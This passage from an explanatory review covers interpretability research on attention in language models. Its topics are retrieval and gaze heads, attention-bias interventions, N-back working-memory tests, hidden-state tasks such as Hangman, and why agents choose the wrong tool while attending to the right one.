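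A second, fairer experiment used a trained probe to predict the five most useful heads from the model's internal state. The model could then read only the text around the positions those heads attended to most. On questions that combine several facts, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.56 with the predicted heads, 0.51 with five fixed heads and about 0.37 with random ones. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, the fixed heads did better than the predicted ones, at 0.54 versus 0.50. A fixed list of heads therefore accounts for much of the retrieval but can miss heads that matter at a particular moment.

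Models also differ in how much their retrieval is concentrated in a few heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their own normal responses to those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking random non-retrieval heads in the copy instead raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.9 points, slightly less than it did with randomly chosen heads masked in the copy. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3-8B's retrieval being spread over more heads.

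### Raising attention while the model writes

If these heads find the right passage, increasing attention to it might improve the answer. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first examined how models fail on Path Traversal, a synthetic task in which the model must get from one node of a network to another by following links listed in the context. Every node on the correct path has only one outgoing link, so each step only requires looking up the next link. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5 percent by attention, but the weight they gave it had fallen sharply.

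The softmax can produce this combination. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 6 and n other tokens have scores of 0. Its weight is

a = e⁶ / (e⁶ + n)

which is 0.29 when n is 1,000 and 0.05 when n is 8,000. The relevant token ranks first in both cases, but contributes much less to the head's output in the longer text.

Ye and colleagues tried to counteract this with three operations at every step:

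1. They run the lower and middle layers and average the attention weights of the query-focused heads, including some influence from previous steps.
2. They select the most attended tokens, which together hold at least 95 percent of this average weight, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. They add log β, with β greater than 1, to the scores of the selected tokens in every head and run the whole model to produce the next token.

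Adding log β multiplies a selected token's weight by β relative to the unselected tokens. Dangal and Shakya applied the same kind of attention bias to function words with little success, but here the selected tokens depend on what information each step requires. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, including under two variants that test whether the choice of tokens matters.

| Tokens that receive extra attention | Path Traversal, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens |
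|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43.4% |
| Chosen at each step by query-focused heads | 33% | 51.2% |
| Chosen at each step by random heads | 20% | 47.0% |
| Chosen once, before the answer begins | 23% | 47.5% |

Choosing the right heads helps most clearly on Path Traversal. On LongBench v2, a set of realistic questions about long documents, random heads produced almost half of the improvement. With 32,000 tokens, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Path Traversal only from 1 to 2 percent, although the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33 percent.

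Because this intervention changes the attention weights directly, the improvements are good evidence that too little attention to the relevant text can cause errors, and that more attention can correct some of them.

### Finding where a model reads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested how much of a lookup researchers can find by observing attention. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that converts an image into tokens and reads them alongside text. They showed it six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They ranked the model's 1,152 attention heads by how much each attended from the last token of the prompt to the panel being asked about. They called the top 100 gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip, the attention of these heads also moved from panel to panel with the story.

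When an attention bias made these heads ignore all but one panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. The same bias did not have this effect in randomly chosen heads, and applying it to all heads made the output unintelligible. A ranking based only on attention had therefore found heads that can control what the model describes.

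Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, then examined the steps before and after the gaze heads. Their images had four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They patched activations between pairs of runs with different layouts and letters, designing the pairs so that the model's answer would show what kind of information a patch carried.

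They found that the model locates the matching panel before it reads the letter. At the word "star", binding heads match the request to the image and record the panel's location. Relay heads carry this location to the last token of the prompt, where gaze heads use it to read the letter. In questions about shapes and objects, language heads also keep the answer in the language of the question. The table shows how many of the heads they found for each step were already on the published list of 100 gaze heads.

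| Step | Heads found by patching | On the published list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the request to a panel | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Relay the panel's location | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Read the panel | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Set the language | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

The published list contained most of the reading heads but few of the others. The change from comics to letters explains only part of this, because when Gandikota and colleagues repeated the attention ranking on their own task, the top 100 heads included 29 of the 32 reading heads but only 6 binding heads, 3 relay heads and no language heads. Patching also identified the reading heads more precisely. Replacing the queries of the 32 heads found by patching with queries from another run redirected the answer to that run's panel in 74.0 percent of cases, compared with 65.3 percent for the 100 heads with the highest attention on the same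 task.

The relay heads carry the panel's location forward, but a heat map of their attention can misleadingly suggest that the model is rereading the question. The heads attend mostly to the word "star" and less to the question mark after it, and the vectors at those positions now contain the panel's location. When the researchers kept these heads' attention weights the same and replaced only the values they read, the answer moved to a different panel in 87.5 percent of cases. Blocking the relay heads' attention to the text reduced correct answers to 7.8 percent, so this step was essential to the lookup.

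The model often didn't need the reading heads. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2 percent of the time, because the tokens between "star" and the answer already carried the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6 percent only when the researchers also blocked the route through those tokens. A heat map of the last token's attention may therefore show where the model is reading now but not that it already has the information.

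A model can also attend to the right place and still misread what is there. In an early trial with all 26 letters, the model made few errors, but in 61 percent of them it answered with a letter that appeared nowhere in the image, such as O for Q. In 97.6 percent of these cases, the published gaze heads were attending to the correct panel.

Attention was more informative about a different error. In longer strips where several panels matched the request, the model sometimes skipped one. The gaze heads gave the most attention to the correct next panel in only 25.4 percent of skips, compared with 95.6 percent of correct answers. In skips, they more often attended to the panel whose letter the model then wrote. But the model had already chosen that panel, and the gaze heads were carrying out the choice. Gandikota and colleagues searched three times for a small set of heads responsible for the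 choice and found none, because the computation is spread over many heads in layers 20 to 25.

Most of these measurements come from artificial images and one 8-billion-parameter model, although the researchers found similar binding, relay and gaze heads in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters. If text-only agents work similarly, the attention weights of well-chosen heads could often show which file a coding agent copied a function name from. Researchers would need to intervene on the earlier steps to find out why the agent chose that file.

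## Memory tests borrowed from psychology

Copying a passcode requires a model to find one item and repeat it. Psychologists' tests of working memory are harder because the relevant item changes at every step and can be confused with similar ones. Language models make many errors on some of these tests even when every item is still in the context, so the errors must arise in finding the right item or in using it.

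### The N-back task

In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. The table shows the correct answers for a short 2-back series.

| Position | Letter | Letter two back (the target) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | no match |
| 2 | t | none | no match |
| 3 | k | k | match |
| 4 | r | t | no match |
| 5 | t | k | no match (lure: t was three back) |
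| 6 | t | r | no match (lure: t was one back) |

In an N-back task, a lure is a letter that matches a recent letter other than the one N steps back. People wrongly report a match most often on lures, which suggests that they remember the letter but confuse its position. They also do worse as N increases. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found a similar decline in ChatGPT, although the series were only 24 letters long and fitted easily into the context window.

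Accuracy is a poor measure here. If a third of the letters are matches, a model that always answers "no match" is right two thirds of the time. Researchers therefore use d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate H, the share of matches that the model reports, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A model with a hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.23 has a d′ of z(0.81) − z(0.23) = 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62. A model that guesses has equal rates, so its d′ is 0 however often it answers "match".

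### Two explanations of the errors

Gong and Zhang looked for the cause in the attention weights. They trained small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, on series of 24 consonants. During training, the weight became concentrated on the letter N positions back, and the models answered more accurately when that letter received more weight. They measured how widely a head spreads its attention by the entropy, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is 0 when one position has all the weight and about 3.2 when 24 positions share it equally. Entropy rose with N while accuracy fell. They inferred that the models become less able to concentrate attention on the right letter as N grows. This became known as the precision account. On this account, a lure error occurs because some of the weight falls on the target's neighbours, so the model reads the wrong letter.

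These findings are correlations. A model that learned the task badly for some other reason might also have diffuse attention. Most of the larger versions Gong and Zhang trained, with two layers or several heads, answered more than 95 percent of items correctly.

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a different explanation. They showed that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, while a wide range of pretrained language models make errors. The pretrained models' representations of several items overlapped, and suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. On this account, the model finds the right letter, but content from other letters mixes with it and corrupts the decision.

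Both accounts predict errors on lures, so we can't distinguish them from behaviour alone. If poor precision causes the errors, attention should be off target when they occur, and sharpening it should help. If interference causes them, attention should be on target, and removing the competing letters should help more than sharpening attention.

### Where attention goes when a model errs

Dongyu Gong, one of the two researchers who proposed the precision account, tested both explanations in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. The test covered 15 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved series and a test series of 24 letters with four lures. Each line gave one letter and then the correct answer, so the model's mistakes didn't carry over into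 later answers.

Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models reported a match on 79 percent of lures next to the target's position, but on only 4 percent of other non-matches. Hu and Lewis (2025) had warned in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that a low score may mean a model has misunderstood the task rather than reached a memory limit. For example, a weak model might compare each letter with the previous one regardless of the instruction. Gong checked which comparison distance best fitted each model's answers. That distance differed from N in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or higher.

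Gong used activation patching between series that differed only in the target letter to find the heads that the task depends on. Gong then measured how much attention the five most important heads gave to the target's line and to the lines just before and after it. A trial counted as on target if the target's line received at least as much attention as either neighbour. The table shows the medians for N = 2 to 4.

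| Trial | Heads on target |
|---|---|
| Match, correctly reported | 88–91% |
| Match, missed | 84–93% |
| Non-match, correctly reported | about 25% |
| Lure, wrongly reported as a match | 4–9% |

On true matches, the heads were on target about as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, so someone looking at a heat map of these heads could not have told a miss from a hit. Gong trained a classifier on correct trials to identify which answer the heads' outputs favoured, then applied it to the misses. In 41 to 57 percent of misses, the heads were on target but their outputs already favoured "no match". In another 27 to 43 percent, the outputs favoured "match", but the later layers lost this correct answer. A similar gap between finding an item and using it appears when agents choose tools.

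Lure errors complicate this account. On 91 to 96 percent of them, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target, as the precision account predicts. Gong proposes that these heads search by content. When the current letter is t, they attend to an earlier t, which on a lure trial is in the wrong place. The model then wrongly accepts that t without taking its distance into account. The low figure for correctly reported non-matches fits this explanation, because it shows that the heads often attend to something other than the target without causing an error. But most of those non-matches were not lures, and Gong does not report the figure for lures that the models correctly rejected, which would be a more telling comparison.

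Lure errors are also too common to treat as an exception. At N = 2 and 3, the median hit rate was 81 percent and the median false-alarm rate was 23 percent. If a third of the letters were matches, as in Gong and Zhang's series, each series had about 1.5 misses and 3.7 false alarms, with most of the false alarms on lures. So attention was on target for most misses, but probably not for most errors overall.

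The models' middle layers encoded how far back the same letter had appeared, which is the information needed to reject the lures, but the models' answers hardly reflected it. Gong trained a probe on the residual stream at the current letter to tell matches from lures, and measured the probability that a randomly chosen match would score higher than a randomly chosen lure, which is 0.5 at chance. The probe scored 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, while the models' own preference for "match" scored 0.63 and 0.58. Even among the lures that a model wrongly called matches, the probe classified 95 percent correctly at N = 2 and 86 percent at N = 3.

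The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an exception to the medians, with its top heads off target on 68 percent of misses at N = 2 and 51 percent at N = 3. Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads. Ablating the top ten heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Attention in five heads may therefore reveal little about how a large model reaches its answer.

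### Sharper attention or less interference

Gong then intervened on the models at N = 2, 3 and 4. Each result is the median change in d′ across combinations of model and N. Gong tested flattening attention and removing the target's letter only at N = 2 and 3.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
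| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the attention of the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the letter information from all earlier items except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove half of a random set of directions of the same number | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |

Sharpening means dividing a head's scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, which shifts weight toward the highest scores. To reduce letter information, Gong averaged the model's vectors for each of the 20 consonants. The differences between these averages span 19 directions in the residual stream. The intervention halved each distractor's component in these directions at every layer. The distractors kept their positions, but their letters became harder to tell apart. This improved d′ in 42 of 43 cases. The median false-alarm rate at N = 2 and 3 fell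 from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate barely changed.

A simple model of the decision shows how this can help so much. Let s be the signal that separates matches from non-matches, b the push that lures give toward "match" (a negative number), D the variance that distractors add and Z the remaining variance. If the intervention removes a fraction r of the distractors' content, then

d′ = (s + (1 − r)b) / √((1 − r)²D + Z)

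With s = 2, b = −0.5, D = 1.5 and Z = 0.5, removing half the distractor content raises d′ from 1.06 to 1.87. Sharpening one head reduces only that head's contribution to b and D, which is small if many heads write distractor content into the residual stream. The formula can't be the whole explanation, though, because it implies that removing all the content would work best. In the experiment, complete removal raised d′ by 0.46, a smaller increase than half-strength removal produced.

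The contrast between +0.05 and +0.60 doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts, because sharpening favours whichever position already has the highest score. On lure errors that position is usually the lure, so sharpening could strengthen the mistake. In a head with an attention sink, sharpening may move weight to the sink. Biasing attention toward the target would directly test whether giving it more weight helps.

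Removing a lure's letter information also changes the lure's keys, so heads that match on that letter may attend to it less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better-placed attention, in which case the precision account would explain part of it. Changing only the values, with the attention weights held fixed, would settle this.

The experiments show that the content of competing items causes many of the errors. There is also good evidence that misses result from a failure after attention has found the target. It is harder to separate the roles of attention and readout in lure errors.

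### Why a second layer helps

Gong also returned to the one-layer model for which the precision account was first proposed. This model has no residual stream and no feed-forward block, so its answer depends only on a weighted average of value vectors. That average is not enough to determine whether two letters are equal, even if attention is perfectly placed.

Suppose the head always gives half its weight to the current letter and half to the target, and the final layer assigns the letter b a score u and the letter k a score v. The pairs bb and kk then score u and v, while bk and kb both score (u + v)/2. Answering correctly requires both u and v to be above some threshold and their average to be below it, which is impossible. Unequal weights don't help, because any weighted average of u and v lies between them.

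A one-layer model must therefore compare the two letters in its attention weights. The query-key product can depend on whether the letters are the same, so the target can receive a different weight on matches than on non-matches, and the final layer can detect this difference. When Gong replaced the attention in trained one-layer models with a fixed mix of the current letter and the target, d′ fell to within 0.07 of zero.

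These models' attention weights are hard to interpret as a record of what the models are using. At N = 1, every trained model gave the target more weight when it matched. At N = 6, only 18 percent did, and the rest gave it less weight when it matched, so a dim target on their heat maps indicates a match.

Even here, the evidence for the original precision account is mixed. The account implies that models with a clearer preference for the right position make fewer lure errors, but Gong found almost no correlation between the two across 300 one-layer models. Sharpening their attention made most of them perform worse. The single layer limits performance because attention has to find the target and compare the letters at the same time.

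A model with two layers and a residual stream can do the task in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the letter that appeared N positions earlier into the vector at the current position, which then contains both letters. The second layer or a feed-forward block can then compare them without interference from the rest of the series. Two-layer models with learned position codes reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, whereas one-layer models declined from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. The copying step requires a suitable position code. Models without a position code, or with one that only favours nearer positions, stayed below a d′ of 2.

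The pretrained models in this study have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough for the two-step solution, so a lack of depth doesn't explain their errors. They evidently don't apply that solution reliably to a task specified only in a prompt.

### From letters to agents

The n-back task differs greatly from an agent's work. Its letters are synthetic and its prompt supplies correct earlier answers, whereas an agent's context contains long and varied items, including the agent's own mistakes. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters showed a similar decline when each chat turn contained one letter, but Gong did not examine attention in that version.

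Interference does appear in larger models and other tasks. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters could recall the latest value of something that had changed repeatedly. Each doubling of the number of earlier values lowered accuracy by about the same amount. A coding agent faces a similar problem when its context contains several versions of one file.

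The resemblance to human memory is limited. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier items disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models, whereas people learning pairs of items typically show the opposite pattern. More than 97 percent of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the models attended to the right value.

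### Choices that were never written down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that N-back doesn't test a language model's working memory, because the model can look up earlier letters in its context, while a person has to remember them after they disappear. Their paper, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (first titled *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*), introduces three tests in which the crucial information never appears in the text.

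In the number-guessing test, researchers asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a standard reply that it had done so, they asked whether the number was 1, and did the same for each of the other numbers, using 200 separate runs per number. If the model settles on one number in each run and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because those models answered "no" almost every time. For the other six, the total ranged from 0.21 to 1.20.

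A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model has stored a choice. One version of GPT-4o, sampled with little randomness, said "yes" to 7 about 90 percent of the time and had a total of 0.99. It would get this result even if it had stored nothing and just favoured 7 afresh each time someone asked. A total near 0 doesn't prove that the model made no choice, either, since it might represent a number internally and still be biased toward "no".

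The yes-no test used only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o avoided contradiction in 13.5 percent of games. This rose to only 27.5 percent when Huang and colleagues named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most failures therefore remained when the model had nothing to remember, so the test also measures how reliably it makes comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to attention favouring recent questions, but they did not measure attention weights.

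The arithmetic test is a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to duplicate, move and remove them. It sets one number aside, and the procedure guarantees that the last remaining number will match it. Without written reasoning, 11 models gave matching numbers in 0 to 26 percent of trials, and nine of them did so in fewer than 6 percent. Among models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial, o3-mini in 97 percent and o4-mini in only 36 percent. Written reasoning puts the numbers into the context, where the model can use attention to retrieve them.

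### Keeping a secret between turns

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these failures are unavoidable. It defines private-state tasks, in which an agent must choose a secret, keep it hidden and answer consistently with it. In Hangman, for example, the agent chooses a word and the player guesses its letters.

Suppose the board shows `_a_e` and the player guesses k. If the secret is "cake", the agent must reveal the k. If it is "game", the agent must say there is no k. An agent that sees only the public conversation receives the same input in both cases, so its reply, even if chosen at random, has the same probabilities in both and can't be guaranteed correct for both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such agent can guarantee answers consistent with a fixed secret while the conversation leaves that secret undetermined.

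The proof depends on the secret being able to differ between two runs with the same conversation. An agent that always chose "cake" would satisfy both conditions, because its choice would be built in. Training can build in such a secret. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to give hints about one word without writing it. In 17 of them, a search of the model's internal vectors placed the hidden word among the top four candidates for at least one group of vectors. The word was present inside the model, but it came from training rather than from a choice during the game.

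Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether models behave as if they had a secret word. They paused a game and continued it in several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board. A model with a fixed secret should confirm the word it revealed and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, as did systems that search stored records of the conversation. Agents answered consistently when they had a private text memory that they updated at each turn.

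Hidden reasoning can serve the same purpose if the model has written the secret there and the system keeps it. The theorem doesn't apply when the system keeps the reasoning, because the agent's input then includes more than the public conversation. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports that many systems discard reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers keep it.

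Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses by how many digits were correct and in the right place. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were right.

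A better player could have stayed consistent without keeping a secret number. At each turn, it could pick a random number that fit all its previous answers and score the guess against that. In simulations, games against such a player took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a player with a real secret number. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a model has remembered a choice.

### What internal vectors can preserve

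One possible reply to the impossibility result is that attention reads internal vectors as well as words, so the keys and values of earlier positions might contain a choice that the model never wrote down. By injecting concepts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a model can use cached information that is absent from the text.

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, and kept keys and values for only the latest 512 positions. The code's own keys and values eventually dropped out of the cache, but later ones remained that the model had computed while the code was still accessible. The models then had to pick the code from four options. One position after they lost direct access to it, accuracy was 100 percent for Muse Glimmer, 97 percent for Mistral 7B and 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Two small Qwen models scored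 47 and 32 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance.

In this setting, a heat map could show attention only to the question and the filler, even though the model was retrieving the code through them. This works only while the system keeps the vectors it computed earlier. When DeLise and Cromelin recomputed the vectors from the last 512 tokens alone, accuracy fell to about chance once the code was outside that window. An agent would lose information about removed text in the same way if its harness shortened the text and the model recomputed the vectors from what remained.

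However, the code had originally been in the text, unlike a free choice. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the tokens and the model's fixed weights completely determine the keys and values. In an ordinary run, only the sampling of tokens is random. If two runs contain exactly the same tokens, their caches contain the same information.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the consequence with a number game. A model is told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several runs are identical up to that point. If the model later samples different numbers when asked to reveal its choice, those differences must have arisen after the question, so no run can have had its own secret number before then.

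The cache can still hold information that follows from the text but isn't written in it. A model might work out the answer to a sum while reading it, or a particular wording might always lead it to favour 7. Later positions could then retrieve that result through attention. The reply is correct about conclusions the model computes from its context, but it doesn't apply to a choice that depended on chance and produced no token.

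The behavioural tests can't show whether a model has such an internal preference but doesn't report it. This matters because, in the N-back task, a probe found information that the models' answers barely used. Shkolnikov likewise cautions that a later answer is poor evidence about an earlier internal state, and does not claim that models cannot represent a hidden target. To find out, researchers would have to look for a favoured number in the vectors at "DONE", change it, and see whether the later answers changed.

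The distinction determines what an agent can carry over from one call to the next. If a coding agent has read that public functions must keep their names, it can use the consequences of that rule through attention in later calls, without a written reminder. But suppose it chooses at random between two equally good repairs. If the harness discards the reasoning where it made the choice, and its visible output doesn't reveal which repair it chose, the next call has to choose again.

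## Choosing the wrong tool while attending to the right one

A harness usually lists an agent's tools near the start of the context, with a name, description and parameters for each. When the agent calls the wrong tool, the model may have overlooked the right one in a long list. Shiyang Chen tested this explanation in *Looking Is Not Picking* by measuring how much attention each tool's definition received.

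### Attention to a tool definition

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo on Friday, and the prompt defines three tools. The table gives hypothetical attention shares.

| Tool | Share of attention on its definition |
|---|---|
| `get_weather_forecast(city, day)` | 6% |
| `get_current_weather(city)` | 4% |
| `search_web(query)` | 1% |

To obtain each share, Chen adds up the weights that a head gives to all the tokens of a definition, then averages over heads and layers. The rest of the attention goes to the request, the other instructions and attention sinks. The attention margin compares the right tool with the others:

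margin = share of the right tool − average share of the other tools

The difference here is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 percentage points. The subtraction cancels out attention that all definitions receive equally. It doesn't correct for length, and longer definitions tend to receive more weight.

Chen measured the margin from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and again from the tokens of the finished call. In a synthetic test with six tools, the margin was 4.5 points when the right tool came first in the list, 2.7 when it was in the middle and 4.1 when it came last. The models chose correctly almost every time wherever the right tool was listed, so on this easy task a 40 percent drop in the margin had little effect on the choice.

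### The right tool usually leads

The main test used 300 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool calls, and three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chen computed how probable each tool's name was as the start of the call, averaged over the name's tokens, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, instead of letting the model write the call. This choice was wrong in 198 of the 900 trials.

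In 80 percent of the 198 failures, the last token of the prompt attended most to the right tool's definition, whereas a tool picked at random would be the right one 21 percent of the time. The wrongly chosen tool received more attention than the right one in only 10 percent of failures, so overlooking the right tool can't explain most of them. This resembles the misses on the N-back task, where attention was on the right item but the answer was still wrong.

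However, many of these failures depend on how Chen recorded the choice. When the same models wrote their own calls for the same requests, they named the right tool 93 percent of the time, which leaves about 64 errors in 900 trials. So in at least 130 of the 198 failures, the model named the right tool when it wrote the call itself. The scoring method may have produced these errors, for example because averaging over tokens favours a long name whose later parts are easy to guess from the first. Where it did, the model attended to the right tool and would have called it, so there is no mismatch between attention and choice to explain.

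### Predicting errors from the margin

The margin predicts errors fairly well in calls that the models wrote themselves. The table's scores are like those of the N-back probe, where 0.5 is chance and 1 would mean that every correct call had a larger margin than every wrong one.

| When Chen measured the margin | Synthetic tools | BFCL requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| After the call | 0.75 | 0.89 |

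The figures from after the call are weaker evidence than they look, because by then the model has already chosen a tool. A head that copies a tool's name attends to the definition that contains it. Leaving out the name tokens lowered the BFCL figure only from 0.89 to 0.88, but the rest of a call is mostly arguments, and a model writing arguments probably reads the parameter list of the tool it has chosen. The figure of 0.79 is therefore a better guide. It means that when a model errs, the right tool tends to have a smaller lead than usual, or none.

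Chen also trained a probe to predict errors from the last layer's residual stream just before the call. On synthetic tools with similar purposes, the probe scored 0.97 and 0.98 in the two models that made enough errors to compare, while the margin scored 0.92 and less than 0.6. On BFCL, the margin did better in one model (0.90 against 0.74) and slightly worse in another (0.82 against 0.86). But the comparison favours the margin, because Chen measured it after the call and gave the probe only the state before it. The margin's advantages are that it needs no training and points to a particular tool.

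### Repairing the same failures

Chen then tried to repair the 198 failures in six ways, all of which relied on knowing the right answer. Two changed the prompt. Two added 8 to the attention scores of the tokens in the right tool's definition, in every head and layer; one included the tokens of the tool's name and the other left them out. The fifth added a steering vector to the residual stream, which moved the model's internal state toward the right tool. The last raised the score of the right tool's name at the model's output.

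| Repair | Failures repaired (of 198) | Correct choices broken (of 702) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Move the right tool to the top of the list | 36 | 36 | 78.0% |
| List the right tool twice | 33 | 29 | 78.4% |
| Attention bias on the whole definition | 180 | 19 | 95.9% |
| Attention bias on the definition without the name | 87 | 272 | 57.4% |
| Steering vector | 180 | 13 | 96.6% |
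| Output bias on the name | 117 | 0 | 91.0% |

Chen concludes that the fault lies in the readout, since changes to the prompt barely help while changes inside the model repair most failures. But the repairs also differ in how strongly they point to the right tool. Moving a tool up the list is only a weak hint. Chen's comparison did not include a prompt instruction to use `get_weather_forecast`, which would probably repair most failures.

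Chen also argues that the attention bias and the steering vector act on the same bottleneck, because they repair largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one of them repaired, both repaired 86.5 percent. But each method repaired 180 of the 198 failures, so the expected overlap would be about 83 percent even if each had repaired a random 180.

The attention bias works partly through copying. The definition includes the tool's name, and extra attention to a name makes the model more likely to write it. When the bias excluded the name, it repaired fewer than half of the failures and broke 272 correct choices. The description therefore has some effect of its own, but biasing attention toward the description alone does more harm than good.

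The bias works best late in the network. In a synthetic test with two models, applying it only in the last quarter of the layers raised the share of correct choices from 82 to 99 percent. When Chen applied it in every layer, the share rose only to 84 percent. Applying it in the first two quarters made the choices worse.

### Control without cause

Extra attention to the right tool repairs the failure even though that tool already had the most, which seems paradoxical. Chen's explanation is that the right tool's lead is too small for the late layers to act on, and the bias enlarges it until they do. That may be correct, but the bias is large enough to allow a simpler explanation, that the head attends to almost nothing except the right tool's definition. Adding 8 to a score multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises a definition from 5 percent of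 a head's attention to more than 99 percent.

Suppose the right tool has 5 percent of the attention and a wrong one has 3 percent, and each percentage point adds 0.1 to a tool's score. Attention then puts the right tool ahead by 0.2. Suppose also that the request shares a word with the wrong tool's name, which adds 1.0 to that tool's score. The wrong tool now wins by 0.8. An attention bias of 8 toward the right tool increases its lead from attention to 9.9. The right tool then wins by 8.9, although the shared word that caused the error still adds 1.0 to the wrong tool's score.

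The repair therefore shows that attention can control the choice of tool, but not that ordinary differences in attention caused the failures. The evidence for control is strong. In four models, the average probability of the right tool rose from 0.18 to 0.90 as Chen raised the bias on that tool's definition from −12 to +12. A large bias toward a wrong tool reduced the right tool's probability to 0.02. Ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters responded similarly.

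Chen argues that the 2019 objections to attention as an explanation don't apply here, because the experiment manipulates attention. But a bias of 8 produces weights that the model is unlikely to produce on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same complaint about Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. A more direct test would take a failed run and give the right tool only as much attention as it usually gets in successful runs. If that repaired the failure, low attention would be a likely cause.

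### Smaller biases and whole calls

Chen's experiment with smaller biases comes closer to this test. In it, the models wrote their own calls.

| Bias | Factor applied to the weight | Right tool named | Right tool and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 93% | 63% |
| +1 | 2.7 | 95% | 61% |
| +2 | 7.4 | 94% | 59% |
| +4 | 55 | 61% | 25% |
| +8 | 2,981 | 20% | 7% |

A bias of 1 corrected 56 percent of the wrong names and made 2 percent of the right ones wrong. A moderate rise in attention can therefore correct some errors, which makes it more plausible that attention contributes to them. The change is still artificial, because it acts on every head and layer at once and requires knowing which tool to favour.

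The bias of 8 worked well when Chen scored the names, but it ruins calls that the models write themselves. To write a call, a model has to read the request and the tokens it has just written, and it probably can't do so when nearly all its attention is on one definition.

None of the biases improved the calls as a whole. A definition lists the arguments a tool takes, but their values come from the request. In a separate evaluation, the models got 57 percent of whole calls right when they wrote freely and 41 percent when Chen made them begin with the right tool's name. Chen attributes the drop to the forced opening, which disrupts the models' usual format for calls.

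### Choosing without knowing the answer

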